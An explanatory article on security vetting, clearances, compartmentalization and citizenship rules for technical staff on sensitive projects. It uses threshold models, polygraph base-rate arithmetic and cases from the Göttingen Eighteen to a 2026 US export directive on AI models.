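# Vetting, security clearance and compartmentalization of technical staff on sensitive projects

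## Clearances, need-to-know and the power of technical staff to refuse

States and companies control who may join secret or dangerous technical projects, how much each person learns and who has to leave. They look into applicants' pasts, require security clearances, and divide information so that few people see how the parts of a project fit together, which is called compartmentalization. Governments developed most of these methods for nuclear weapons and intelligence work in the 1940s and 1950s, and AI companies now use some of them. The methods help keep secrets from spies and thieves, but they also affect whether the people doing the work could stop it by refusing together.

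In West Germany, eighteen nuclear scientists, among them the Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published a declaration on 12 April 1957 against plans by Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and his defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, to give the new German army tactical nuclear weapons. According to Braun, in *60 Jahre Göttinger Erklärung*, a remark Adenauer had made to the press a week earlier prompted the declaration. The signatories explained that a "tactical" atomic bomb is as destructive as any other. In *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) pledged that none of them would take part in any way in making, testing or using atomic weapons, though they would go on working for civil nuclear energy.

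These scientists were insiders. According to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?*, an anniversary article for physicists, when the government set up an Atomic Commission in January 1956, Strauss, then the minister for atomic affairs, chaired it, Hahn became one of his three deputies, and Heisenberg was a member. The declaration badly embarrassed the government. *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (The Spectator, 1957) reported that Adenauer hurried to a party meeting to insist that the scientists were meddling in things they did not understand.

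The declaration had little effect as a veto, however. West Germany had no bomb project for the eighteen to leave, and the army could get its weapons from abroad. The American defense secretary had said in 1956 that the United States was willing in principle to supply its European allies with tactical nuclear weapons, according to *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the period. Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer and Strauss also wanted West Germany to be able to produce its own nuclear weapons. If he is right, the pledge may have stopped a project before it began, but this is hard to establish because a refusal in advance leaves few traces. Adenauer won the federal election that autumn with 50.2 percent of the vote. The declaration had a clearer effect on the public, and the University of Göttingen treats it as the signal for the mass movement against nuclear arms in the following year.

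### The collective technical veto

A collective technical veto is the power of technical staff to stop or change a project by jointly refusing to work on it. It requires five conditions, and each of the usual security tools weakens at least one of them.

1. Enough staff object. An employer can keep objectors out through vetting, through loyalty screening (vetting that asks about political belief and association), or simply by letting willing engineers volunteer for the work.
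2. They know what they are building. Compartmentalization can leave people expert in a component and ignorant of its use.
3. They can find one another, as Leo Szilard had to in 1945 when he collected signatures for his petition on the use of the atomic bomb. Sealed compartments make this harder, and monitoring makes it riskier.
4. They can bear the cost of refusing. Losing a clearance can mean losing an occupation, and the state may go much further, as the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov learned when he turned dissident.
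5. They cannot be replaced in time. A reserve of cleared specialists takes away their leverage, and so does another supplier.

The Göttingen Eighteen understood the weapons they objected to, knew one another, and were hard to punish because they were established professors. They failed because the American arsenal did not depend on their help.

The theory behind the veto comes from Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he argued that rulers get all their power from people who obey and assist them. He listed six sources of that power, including authority, money, the means of punishment, and "skills and knowledge," which scientists and engineers supply and can withhold. Sharp thought that whether disobedience thwarts a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions stop cooperating and how much the ruler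 needs them. Isolated refusals achieve little because people with no organization of their own can be "dealt with one by one." He added that punishment itself requires helpers. Security work also depends on investigators, guards and colleagues willing to report what they see.

The peace researcher Brian Martin thought the division into rulers and subjects too simple. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates, as Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, pointed out. Workers differ in status, skill and pay, some owe the regime favors, and many live tolerably well under the system they would have to defy. A company whose workers walk out can usually hire others. (Martin still rated Sharp's theory far above its academic rivals as a tool for activists.)

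His objections apply to laboratories almost unchanged. A group leader with doubts about a weapon is also responsible for people whose salaries depend on it. Laboratory staff may be harder to replace than factory workers, since a project can depend on a few hundred specialists who can't be replaced at short notice. That gives a small group unusual leverage, but it also means the employer has only a small group to worry about. Factory workers on strike normally know what the factory makes, while people on a secret project may not know what they are working on, so knowledge has to be one of the conditions for a veto.

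### Eligibility, access and need-to-know

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. The United States has three levels, based on the harm that a leak would do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), disclosure of Confidential information would cause "damage" to national security, of Secret information "serious damage," and of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage." A federal agency has to sponsor a person for work that requires a clearance, so nobody can obtain one on their own initiative. After a background investigation, the agency grants or denies the clearance, a decision known as adjudication. Both civil servants and employees of private contractors go through this process.

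*Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a finding of need-to-know before a person may see classified information. Whoever already holds the information makes the need-to-know finding, by judging whether the person asking requires that specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function."

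Suppose an engineer with a Top Secret clearance works on the casing of a missile and asks a colleague about the warhead. Her clearance also makes her eligible for Secret and Confidential material, but it doesn't entitle her to see any particular file. The colleague must verify her clearance, consider what her task requires, and challenge the request if it seems ill-founded. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to the staff. Because need is defined by the task, it is hard for her to justify a request to learn the project's purpose so that she can decide whether to keep working on it.

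The order also limits how many people hold clearances. Agencies may clear only as many employees as their functions require, may not clear people just to make it easier for them to move around a building, and must end access when the need for it ends.

Two further categories restrict access to some material within the classification levels. Sensitive Compartmented Information concerns intelligence sources and methods. Special Access Programs protect highly sensitive policies and projects, mostly at the Top Secret level. Access to either requires a stricter background investigation than access to other information at the same level. The head of the agency that creates a Special Access Program generally sets the procedures for entering it, and belonging to one program does not give a person access to another unless they need the information in it.

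These rules exist to prevent theft, sabotage and espionage, which is a legitimate purpose. The 1995 order starts from the premise that leaks can cost lives. It lets investigators request a cleared person's financial records when there are credible signs that the person is passing secrets to a foreign power, when the person has heavy debts or unexplained wealth, or when the person had an opportunity to disclose something already known to be lost. Refusing to work is different because it discloses no secrets, and an engineer who objects to a weapon has as much reason as anyone to want it kept from thieves. But rules against spying also limit what honest staff can learn and tell one another, whether or not anyone intended them to.

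### Why a few early objectors matter

Screening staff will at best catch a few of the likely objectors. Whether that is enough depends on how refusals spread. The standard model of this comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) considers choices with two options, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, in which a person's costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does, because only then do the benefits seem to him or her to exceed the costs. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose livelihood depends on a clearance should have a higher threshold for refusing than one who could take a civilian job next week.

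Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 protests unprompted, the person with threshold 1 then joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the protest ends with one participant because nobody is willing to be second.

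In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) the share that has joined by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered group one percent of people have a threshold of one percent or less, so it stops at one percent. Nor does the effect depend on so artificial a spread of opinion. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. While the standard deviation stayed below about 12.2, no more than about six people in 100 ended up joining; just above that value nearly everyone did, with the average unchanged.

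An employer who fears a collective refusal may therefore achieve more by removing the one or two people who would speak first than by changing general opinion, even when misgivings are widespread among the staff. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme case, a group in which everyone would join as soon as one other person did. This group is far readier to act than Granovetter's crowd, but nobody acts because nobody is willing to go first.

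The same paper gives a reason to doubt that such a gap holds for long. In one simulation, people departed from their thresholds at random, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. In groups of 100 with thresholds spread around 25, only a quarter of protests took off when everyone followed the rule exactly. With the small errors, practically all of them did within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted out of turn and bridged the gap. Groups of ten remained unpredictable. Removing early objectors should therefore work best on small teams and over short periods. The simulation probably overstates the objectors' chances, though, because simulated people can drop out and rejoin without penalty, whereas an engineer who speaks up too soon may lose her clearance and be unable to return.

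Granovetter also assumes in his basic model that everyone can see what everyone else does. Secret work breaks that assumption, and extending his example shows the effect. If the original 100 people are split at random into ten sealed rooms of ten, and each person counts only the protesters in the same room, nine rooms have nobody with a threshold of 0 and stay quiet. In the tenth, the person with threshold 0 protests, and the chance that the person with threshold 1 is there to join is 9 in 99, or one in eleven. So ten times out of eleven, only one person protests and the ninety people in the other rooms never hear of it, even though no opinion has changed and the employer has dismissed nobody.

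Silence can have a similar effect even where staff are not compartmentalized. When people hide their views because they think almost no one shares them, more than enough others may agree to push them past their thresholds for acting, but none of them knows it. Granovetter called this pluralistic ignorance, a term he took from the sociologist Robert Merton.

The model's other weakness is also a problem for the employer. Thresholds can't be observed until people act, and they vary with the situation, so someone who would sign a petition at once may be the last to resign. Granovetter reports that David Dozier used the characteristics of women in 18 Korean villages to estimate their thresholds for adopting family planning, then forecast adoption in five other villages. His forecasts beat conventional methods only when those characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds.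 Dozier had nearly ten years of records showing who had adopted and when. A security officer has no comparable record of refusals, and must judge from an applicant's debts, friends and past conduct who might be the first to object.

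## How a background investigation works and how well it predicts

The American clearance process gathers evidence about an applicant's past in a fixed order. Suppose a defense contractor offers a software engineer a job on a missile-guidance program, and the job requires a Top Secret clearance.

### From job offer to decision

The contractor's security officer starts the case with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reports in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that DCSA carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. GAO divides the process into initiation, investigation and adjudication.

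Initiation is mostly paperwork. The engineer gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about her life. Agencies have used the same three forms for more than 30 years and only recently began replacing them with a single new one. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that leads vetting reform, agencies collected just over 300 copies of the new form between April and June 2026. An incomplete file goes back to the sender, and resolving a rejected case takes 12.5 days on average.

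Investigators then check what the applicant wrote. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a professor who spent nearly 30 years in American intelligence says they may examine her jobs, finances, travel, foreign contacts, drug use and any criminal conduct, and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives. They may also look at her public social media posts. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists a separate directive on the use of social media in vetting.

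Some agencies also give a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily processes while the person answers questions. The CIA requires its applicants to take one. The guidance engineer may never have to, since requirements vary with the position and level of access.

The file then goes to an adjudicator, who judges it against the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each one lists conduct that may disqualify a person and circumstances that may excuse it. Unpaid debts count against the engineer,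 for example, but less so if she fell behind after losing a job and then acted responsibly.

Adjudicators must consider the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was at the time and whether it is likely to recur. A concern under a single guideline can still be enough for a refusal. Adjudicators may approve an applicant only if access is "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. They can also approve with a warning or a condition, such as submitting regular financial statements. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions.

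Automated record checks continue for as long as she holds her clearance. They have almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigations, which DCSA stopped offering in June 2026.

### How many people hold clearances and how long they wait

In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, 1.3 million of them at the Top Secret level. That was the most recent full count available to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022). According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA officials told contractors in 2026 that about 984,000 industry employees make up roughly a quarter of the people enrolled in the agency's main program of automated checks. That implies about 3.9 million enrollees, which suggests a population of similar size, although some enrollees hold public trust positions that don't require a clearance. Eligibility also overstates the number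 of people who see secrets, because some eligible people have no current access and others have left their jobs.

Agencies took an average of 206 days to process the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret cases in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. The average for all cases would be higher, since this figure excludes the slowest 10 percent.

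The process has sped up since then. By the same method, the Performance Accountability Council reports 148 days for the first quarter of 2026, against a new target of 75. ClearanceJobs, which averages all cases, reports 243 days for a contractor's initial Top Secret clearance, made up of 20 for initiation, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. Because the methods differ, these figures don't show that contractors wait 95 days longer or that the trend has reversed. For the guidance engineer, 243 days is probably the better estimate.

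All of these numbers may be inaccurate. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had supplied for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Much of the data that officials gave to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Agency officials told GAO they had corrected the method for fiscal year 2025. Czyz reported that Top Secret cases had been getting slower since fiscal year 2022, but some of that slowdown may be due to the corrected method.

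The delays matter to the fifth condition for a collective refusal, that the employer cannot replace the staff in time. If fifty cleared engineers quit a project together, clearing fifty outsiders could take five to eight months at current speeds. But the council's *Supplemental Metrics* (2026) show that DCSA needs about two days to approve the move of an already vetted worker within the Defense Department. So the delays give engineers leverage only if few people who are already cleared have their skills.

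A government can also let people start work before their vetting is complete. According to the same metrics, about 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting can begin on a preliminary decision. However, only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes many jobs that don't involve classified information. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim Top Secret access for incoming officials for up to six months, according to Homeland Security Newswire. He could presumably do the same for replacement engineers if he thought a project was urgent enough.

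### Which guidelines could catch an objector

An applicant who has moral doubts about missiles should still pass if she is solvent, sober and truthful, and has kept her doubts to herself. None of the 13 guidelines lists opposition to a weapon, a war or a government policy as a ground for refusal, and none mentions turning down an assignment.

The allegiance guideline is narrower than its name suggests. The Security Executive Agent acknowledges that there is "no positive test for allegiance" and has adjudicators look for negative indicators instead, such as support for sabotage, terrorism or sedition. One clause is broader and covers "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to influence the government or to keep officials from doing their duties. Read literally, this could include an applicant who sympathizes with activists blocking the road to a weapons plant. Signing a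 lawful petition would not meet the description. The adjudicator may also overlook involvement that was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest, or that happened long ago.

The outside activities guideline may be a greater problem for a politically active engineer. It raises a concern about paid or volunteer work for any organization, foreign or domestic, that analyzes, discusses or publishes material on defense, intelligence, foreign affairs or protected technology. An arms-control group fits that description. She can resolve the concern if the security office finds no conflict with her duties, or if she gives up the work when told to. In either case the security office learns about the work, because failing to report an outside activity when required can itself disqualify her.

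The guideline on protected information applies after an engineer has joined. It covers leaks to the press and "inappropriate efforts" to see protected information outside her need-to-know. She therefore risks her clearance if she tries to find out what her component is for, even if she tells no one. Circulating a protest letter on a classified network could fall under the guideline on information technology, which covers any unauthorized use of a system.

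Personal conduct is the heading most open to interpretation. It includes "disruptive" behavior, breaking a written commitment to an employer and unwillingness to follow rules, and a hostile adjudicator could apply those phrases to much workplace organizing. Under the same heading, anyone who refuses without reasonable cause to answer investigators' lawful questions, or to take a required polygraph, will normally be denied a clearance or lose it. An engineer who refuses such questioning on grounds of conscience will therefore normally be excluded before she has said anything about weapons.

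The remaining guidelines apply to an objector only incidentally. An arrest at a demonstration falls under criminal conduct, even without a conviction, and friendships with foreign peace activists could fall under foreign influence. Drinking, debts, drug use, sexual behavior and mental illness have no particular connection with objecting to a weapon. The directive's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination includes religion but not political opinion, so a Quaker has a protection on paper that a secular pacifist lacks.

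On the whole, the guidelines are better at deterring objectors from acting than at keeping them out. They make it risky to learn what a project is for or to work with outside groups that might help.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Even spies, whom the process is meant to find, are hard to identify because they are so rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), a National Academies report, illustrates this with a hypothetical agency that gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, including 10 spies who don't try to beat it. If the test is set sensitively enough to catch 80 percent of the spies, about 1,600 employees fail, of whom only eight are spies. The other two spies pass.

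The share of real spies among those who fail follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of employees who are spies, *s* the chance that a spy fails the test and *f* the chance that an innocent person fails it. Then

P(spy | fails) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, which gives roughly 0.005. Only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy, although the test catches most spies and clears most innocent people. The innocent outnumber the spies by 999 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

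The agency can make the test more lenient, so that only about 40 innocent people fail. It then misses most of the spies.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people who fail | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | about 1,600 | 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | about 40 | 1 in 21 |

The second setting flags about 1,550 fewer innocent employees than the first but misses six more spies. The National Academies' committee found neither result acceptable. Only a more accurate test would reduce both kinds of error at once.

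The example assumes a more accurate polygraph than laboratory studies typically found. If scores follow the usual bell curves, both settings in the table imply an accuracy index of about 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data. The council judged the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". Its news release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), advised the government not to rely on the test for screening employees, but said it does much better than chance when investigators ask about a specific known event, such as a theft.

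In response, officials put some limits on the polygraph. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The 2017 guidelines bar adjudicators from acting against anyone based only on the examiner's reading of the charts. Defenders of the polygraph argue that fear of it deters spies and prompts people to confess, which may be true even if the test is inaccurate.

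The true base rate is probably far below one in 1,000. Herbig (2017), in *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015*, identified 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses over nearly seventy years. If one in 1,000 of the 4.2 million people eligible in 2019 had been a spy, there would have been 4,200 spies at once, about twenty times Herbig's total. If the rate were one in 100,000, there would have been 42. The sensitive test would then catch 34 of them and fail about 672,000 innocent people, or about 20,000 for every spy caught.

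The same arithmetic applies to any warning sign in a background investigation. Many people have debts or foreign relatives and hardly any of them spy, so most of the people an adjudicator turns away for these reasons would have been harmless. The government accepts turning away harmless people when it resolves every doubt in favor of security.

When an employer screens for objectors, a larger share of the people it flags might be real cases than when it screens for spies, because misgivings about a weapon can be much more common than treason. If one employee in ten would refuse to work on a project, a test as good as the sensitive polygraph would flag 2,240 of 10,000 people, and 800 of them, more than a third, would be real objectors. Nobody has shown that such a test exists, and an employer that removed everyone it flagged would lose over a fifth of its staff. The employer could try to remove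 only the few who would speak first, who are so important in Granovetter's threshold model, but that trait is rare, so most of the people flagged would again be the wrong ones.

### What the known spies and leakers had in common

Herbig worked at the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research group whose espionage database goes back to 1947. She used press reports and other public sources to compare people who began spying before 1980, during the 1980s, and from 1990 onward.

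The motives of American spies have changed. Taylor and Snow's *Cold War Spies* found that money was the main motive in 55.4 percent of the Cold War cases it collected. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* cites a study by Herbig, which found that loyalty to another country was the sole or main motive of fewer than one in five Americans charged with spying between 1947 and 1990, but of about half of those charged since. Even so, 65 percent of American spies were native-born, according to Secrecy News' *The Changing Face* (2008), which cites the same study.

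The guidelines fit this history well. Debts and unexplained wealth fall under the financial guideline, and two others deal with foreign ties. But the research is a limited test of vetting because it includes only people the authorities caught and can't include rejected applicants who would have spied. A low number of known spies could mean that vetting works, that spies are rare anyway or that many go undetected. A database of espionage offenses also doesn't cover engineers who refused to work on a project.

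How well a background investigation predicts espionage depends more on when a person decides to spy than on why. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), citing a 2002 PERSEREC study by Herbig and Wiskoff, says that employers occasionally hire someone who has already decided to spy and hides it, but that people more often come to see espionage as an attractive choice later, when their circumstances have changed. This comparison does not include a percentage, and the balance may differ between spies who work for money and those who act from conviction.

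The most famous cases show both patterns. In two of them, the spy had a conflicting loyalty before starting the job. Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party as a student and was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Ana Montes was working with Cuban intelligence before she became an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Because there was already something to find, a better investigation could in principle have stopped either of them.

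Others changed after they gained access. Aldrich Ames had been with the CIA for about two decades when he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, and Robert Hanssen had been an FBI agent for about three years when he first did so. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with friends in an online chat group, apparently to impress them.

The remaining four acted, by their own accounts, largely because of what they had learned. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, approached the Soviets later that year because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. He is a borderline case because he already had left-wing sympathies. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Marine officer, had supported the Vietnam War while working at the Pentagon. He turned against it after spending two years in Vietnam and closely reading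 the government's secret history of the war, which he then copied and gave to the press. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she sent military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden had held intelligence jobs for years before he disclosed the National Security Agency's surveillance programs in 2013.

Nine notorious people are not a representative sample, and all nine are known for disclosing secrets rather than for refusing to work. Still, Ellsberg's case shows that vetting can do little about a later change of conscience. An investigator who interviewed his friends and colleagues in the early 1960s would have correctly reported that he was a committed Cold Warrior.

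Secrecy rules make the difficulty even greater for the guidance engineer. Investigators can ask about her debts, her friends and the groups she has joined, but they can't describe the secret part of the program and ask whether she would object to it, because she isn't yet cleared to know what the missile is for. If she does object, she will probably realize it only after she has started work and has a clearance she could lose.

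## Citizenship rules and the foreign-born AI workforce

Executive Order 12968 of 1995 makes only American citizens eligible for a Top Secret clearance, so a contractor can't put forward an engineer with a green card (permanent residence), however clean her record. This does little harm in fields where enough Americans have the skills, but it rules out a large part of the AI workforce.

### The exception for noncitizens

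The order's one narrow exception lets an agency with compelling reasons give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project or contract. The defense industry calls this a Limited Access Authorization. The holder may see only what the United States would release to his own country, and investigators must be able to look into the past ten years of his life. A defense contractor must also show that it can't readily find a citizen for the work. The authorization never covers Top Secret material or nuclear weapons data.

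Under these rules, a British machine-learning researcher could learn a fair amount about a secret project, while a Chinese researcher could learn almost nothing. Both would probably know less about the project's purpose than the cleared citizens working alongside them, and so would be less able to judge whether to refuse the work.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Most AI research is unclassified, and export law matters more there than clearances do. It restricts "foreign persons," broadly those who are not citizens, permanent residents, or protected refugees or asylees. A researcher with a green card is therefore not a foreign person under export law, but still does not meet the citizenship requirement for a clearance.

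According to Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026), when a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, US law treats this as an export to that person's country of nationality. This is called a deemed export, and the company may need a license for it. There are exceptions for some technology and for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one employee. Officials study the employee's résumé for signs that the technology might be diverted, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until they decide.

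Companies handle this with technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may access controlled material and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Chipmakers, defense contractors and universities have used such plans for decades. A good plan restricts access to a few areas and lets most foreign staff work normally.

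AI makes it harder to keep controlled information from foreign employees. A chip design is stored in a file, and an access log shows who opened it, but an internal AI model can generate controlled information in reply to a question. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want AI companies to log what employees ask and what the model answers. Safety tests are especially difficult because someone checking whether a model can help build a chemical or biological weapon may receive controlled data in the process. For data covered by the State Department's arms regulations, the government has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, and Khawam and Schnabel expect that companies may have to keep them off such tests altogether. Yet these tests are also the most likely to give an employee grounds for refusing to continue, and a Chinese researcher excluded from them could help train a model without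 learning the most alarming things about it.

### How many AI researchers are foreign

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Khawam and Schnabel cite this estimate along with figures from the think tank MacroPolo. In those figures, 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, and 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. The last figure presumably covers only an elite, not everyone who studied AI in China.

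A citizenship rule would exclude fewer people than these numbers suggest. The 70 percent includes immigrants who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and people with Chinese degrees aren't necessarily Chinese citizens. Companies don't publish the share of their staff who are noncitizens. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, says only that "many" of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. LawAI, a legal research institute, is similarly vague in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which warns that the clearance rules would keep a "significant portion" of the country's AI experts from helping the government in a crisis.

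### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the government showed how quickly it could shut foreign staff out of unclassified work. Administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to Khawam and Schnabel's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Industry objections kept the proposal out of the executive order on AI that President Trump announced on 2 June. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the core of that order as a voluntary framework for testing new models' cybersecurity risks.

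Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to two of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all users, including Americans. It couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

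Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the demonstration it had seen trivial. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick feared exploitation by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A source told Albergotti (2026), for *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. These explanations all concern outsiders, and none includes an accusation against Anthropic's foreign employees, who came under the order because of their nationality.

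The legal basis was new as well. BIS had advised companies for years that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and the industry had relied on that advice. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

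Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as expressly including deemed exports in the withdrawal. The government had excluded a whole category of staff in an afternoon, although it takes months to clear one person.

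No published rule has since settled the position of foreign staff. A January 2025 rule required a license to export the weights of the largest closed models to any country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that the rule required no license for deemed exports, so it did not affect foreign employees in the United States. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and BIS formally removed the control on model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement restricts data centers that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, so it does not depend on an engineer's citizenship.

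AI companies cannot yet predict whether their next model will bring another letter, and Congress could go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access by a "foreign person," according to The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column critical of the bill. The bill was still a proposal when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) appeared in mid-November.

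### Exclusion or risk-based vetting

Supporters of exclusion mostly worry about China. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the Energy Department in June 2026 to curb Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which had received more than 5,000 visits from them in fiscal year 2025, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The senators have also introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access for people from adversary countries. They cite China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist the intelligence services. The argument has some force, because even a loyal researcher may have parents in Shanghai whom the state can threaten, and a background check can't detect pressure that hasn't been applied yet.

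But a ban treats thousands of harmless people as suspects to stop a few. According to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), the first Trump administration's China Initiative charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. Exclusion can also drive talent to a rival country, as when the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen left for China in 1955 after losing his clearance. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that pushing Chinese AI researchers out could squander the American lead.

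Khawam and Schnabel would base vetting on an employee's contacts and conduct. Most foreign staff would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting. State privacy law is an obstacle because California requires employers to disclose certain outside investigations to the person being investigated. Khawam and Schnabel hope for federal help, which a June 2026 presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) appears to promise.

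This is fairer than a ban, but perhaps less so in practice than on paper. Under the arms regulations it is modeled on, regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals are warning signs. Nearly every Chinese researcher with family in China would show both. Unless reviewers learn to discount such ties, they may exclude largely the same people as a ban would.

### Naturalization and waivers in the Manhattan Project

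The government could also naturalize the people it needs, or waive the citizenship requirement for them. An immigrant ordinarily needs five years as a permanent resident before naturalizing, and Chinese and Indian applicants often wait years for the green card itself. One provision shortens the residence requirement for no more than five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security. Naturalization wouldn't guarantee a clearance, since an adjudicator could still count relatives abroad against the new citizen.

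The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, made such exceptions. In 1940 the American authorities still kept foreign-born scientists off the official committee on uranium, and Army investigators advised against employing Enrico Fermi, an Italian, or Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, on secret work. The project employed both anyway because they were indispensable. When the United States went to war with Italy in December 1941, Fermi became an enemy alien and needed permission to travel. The government lifted that status for Italians in October 1942. Less than two months later Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, and he became an American citizen only in 1944.

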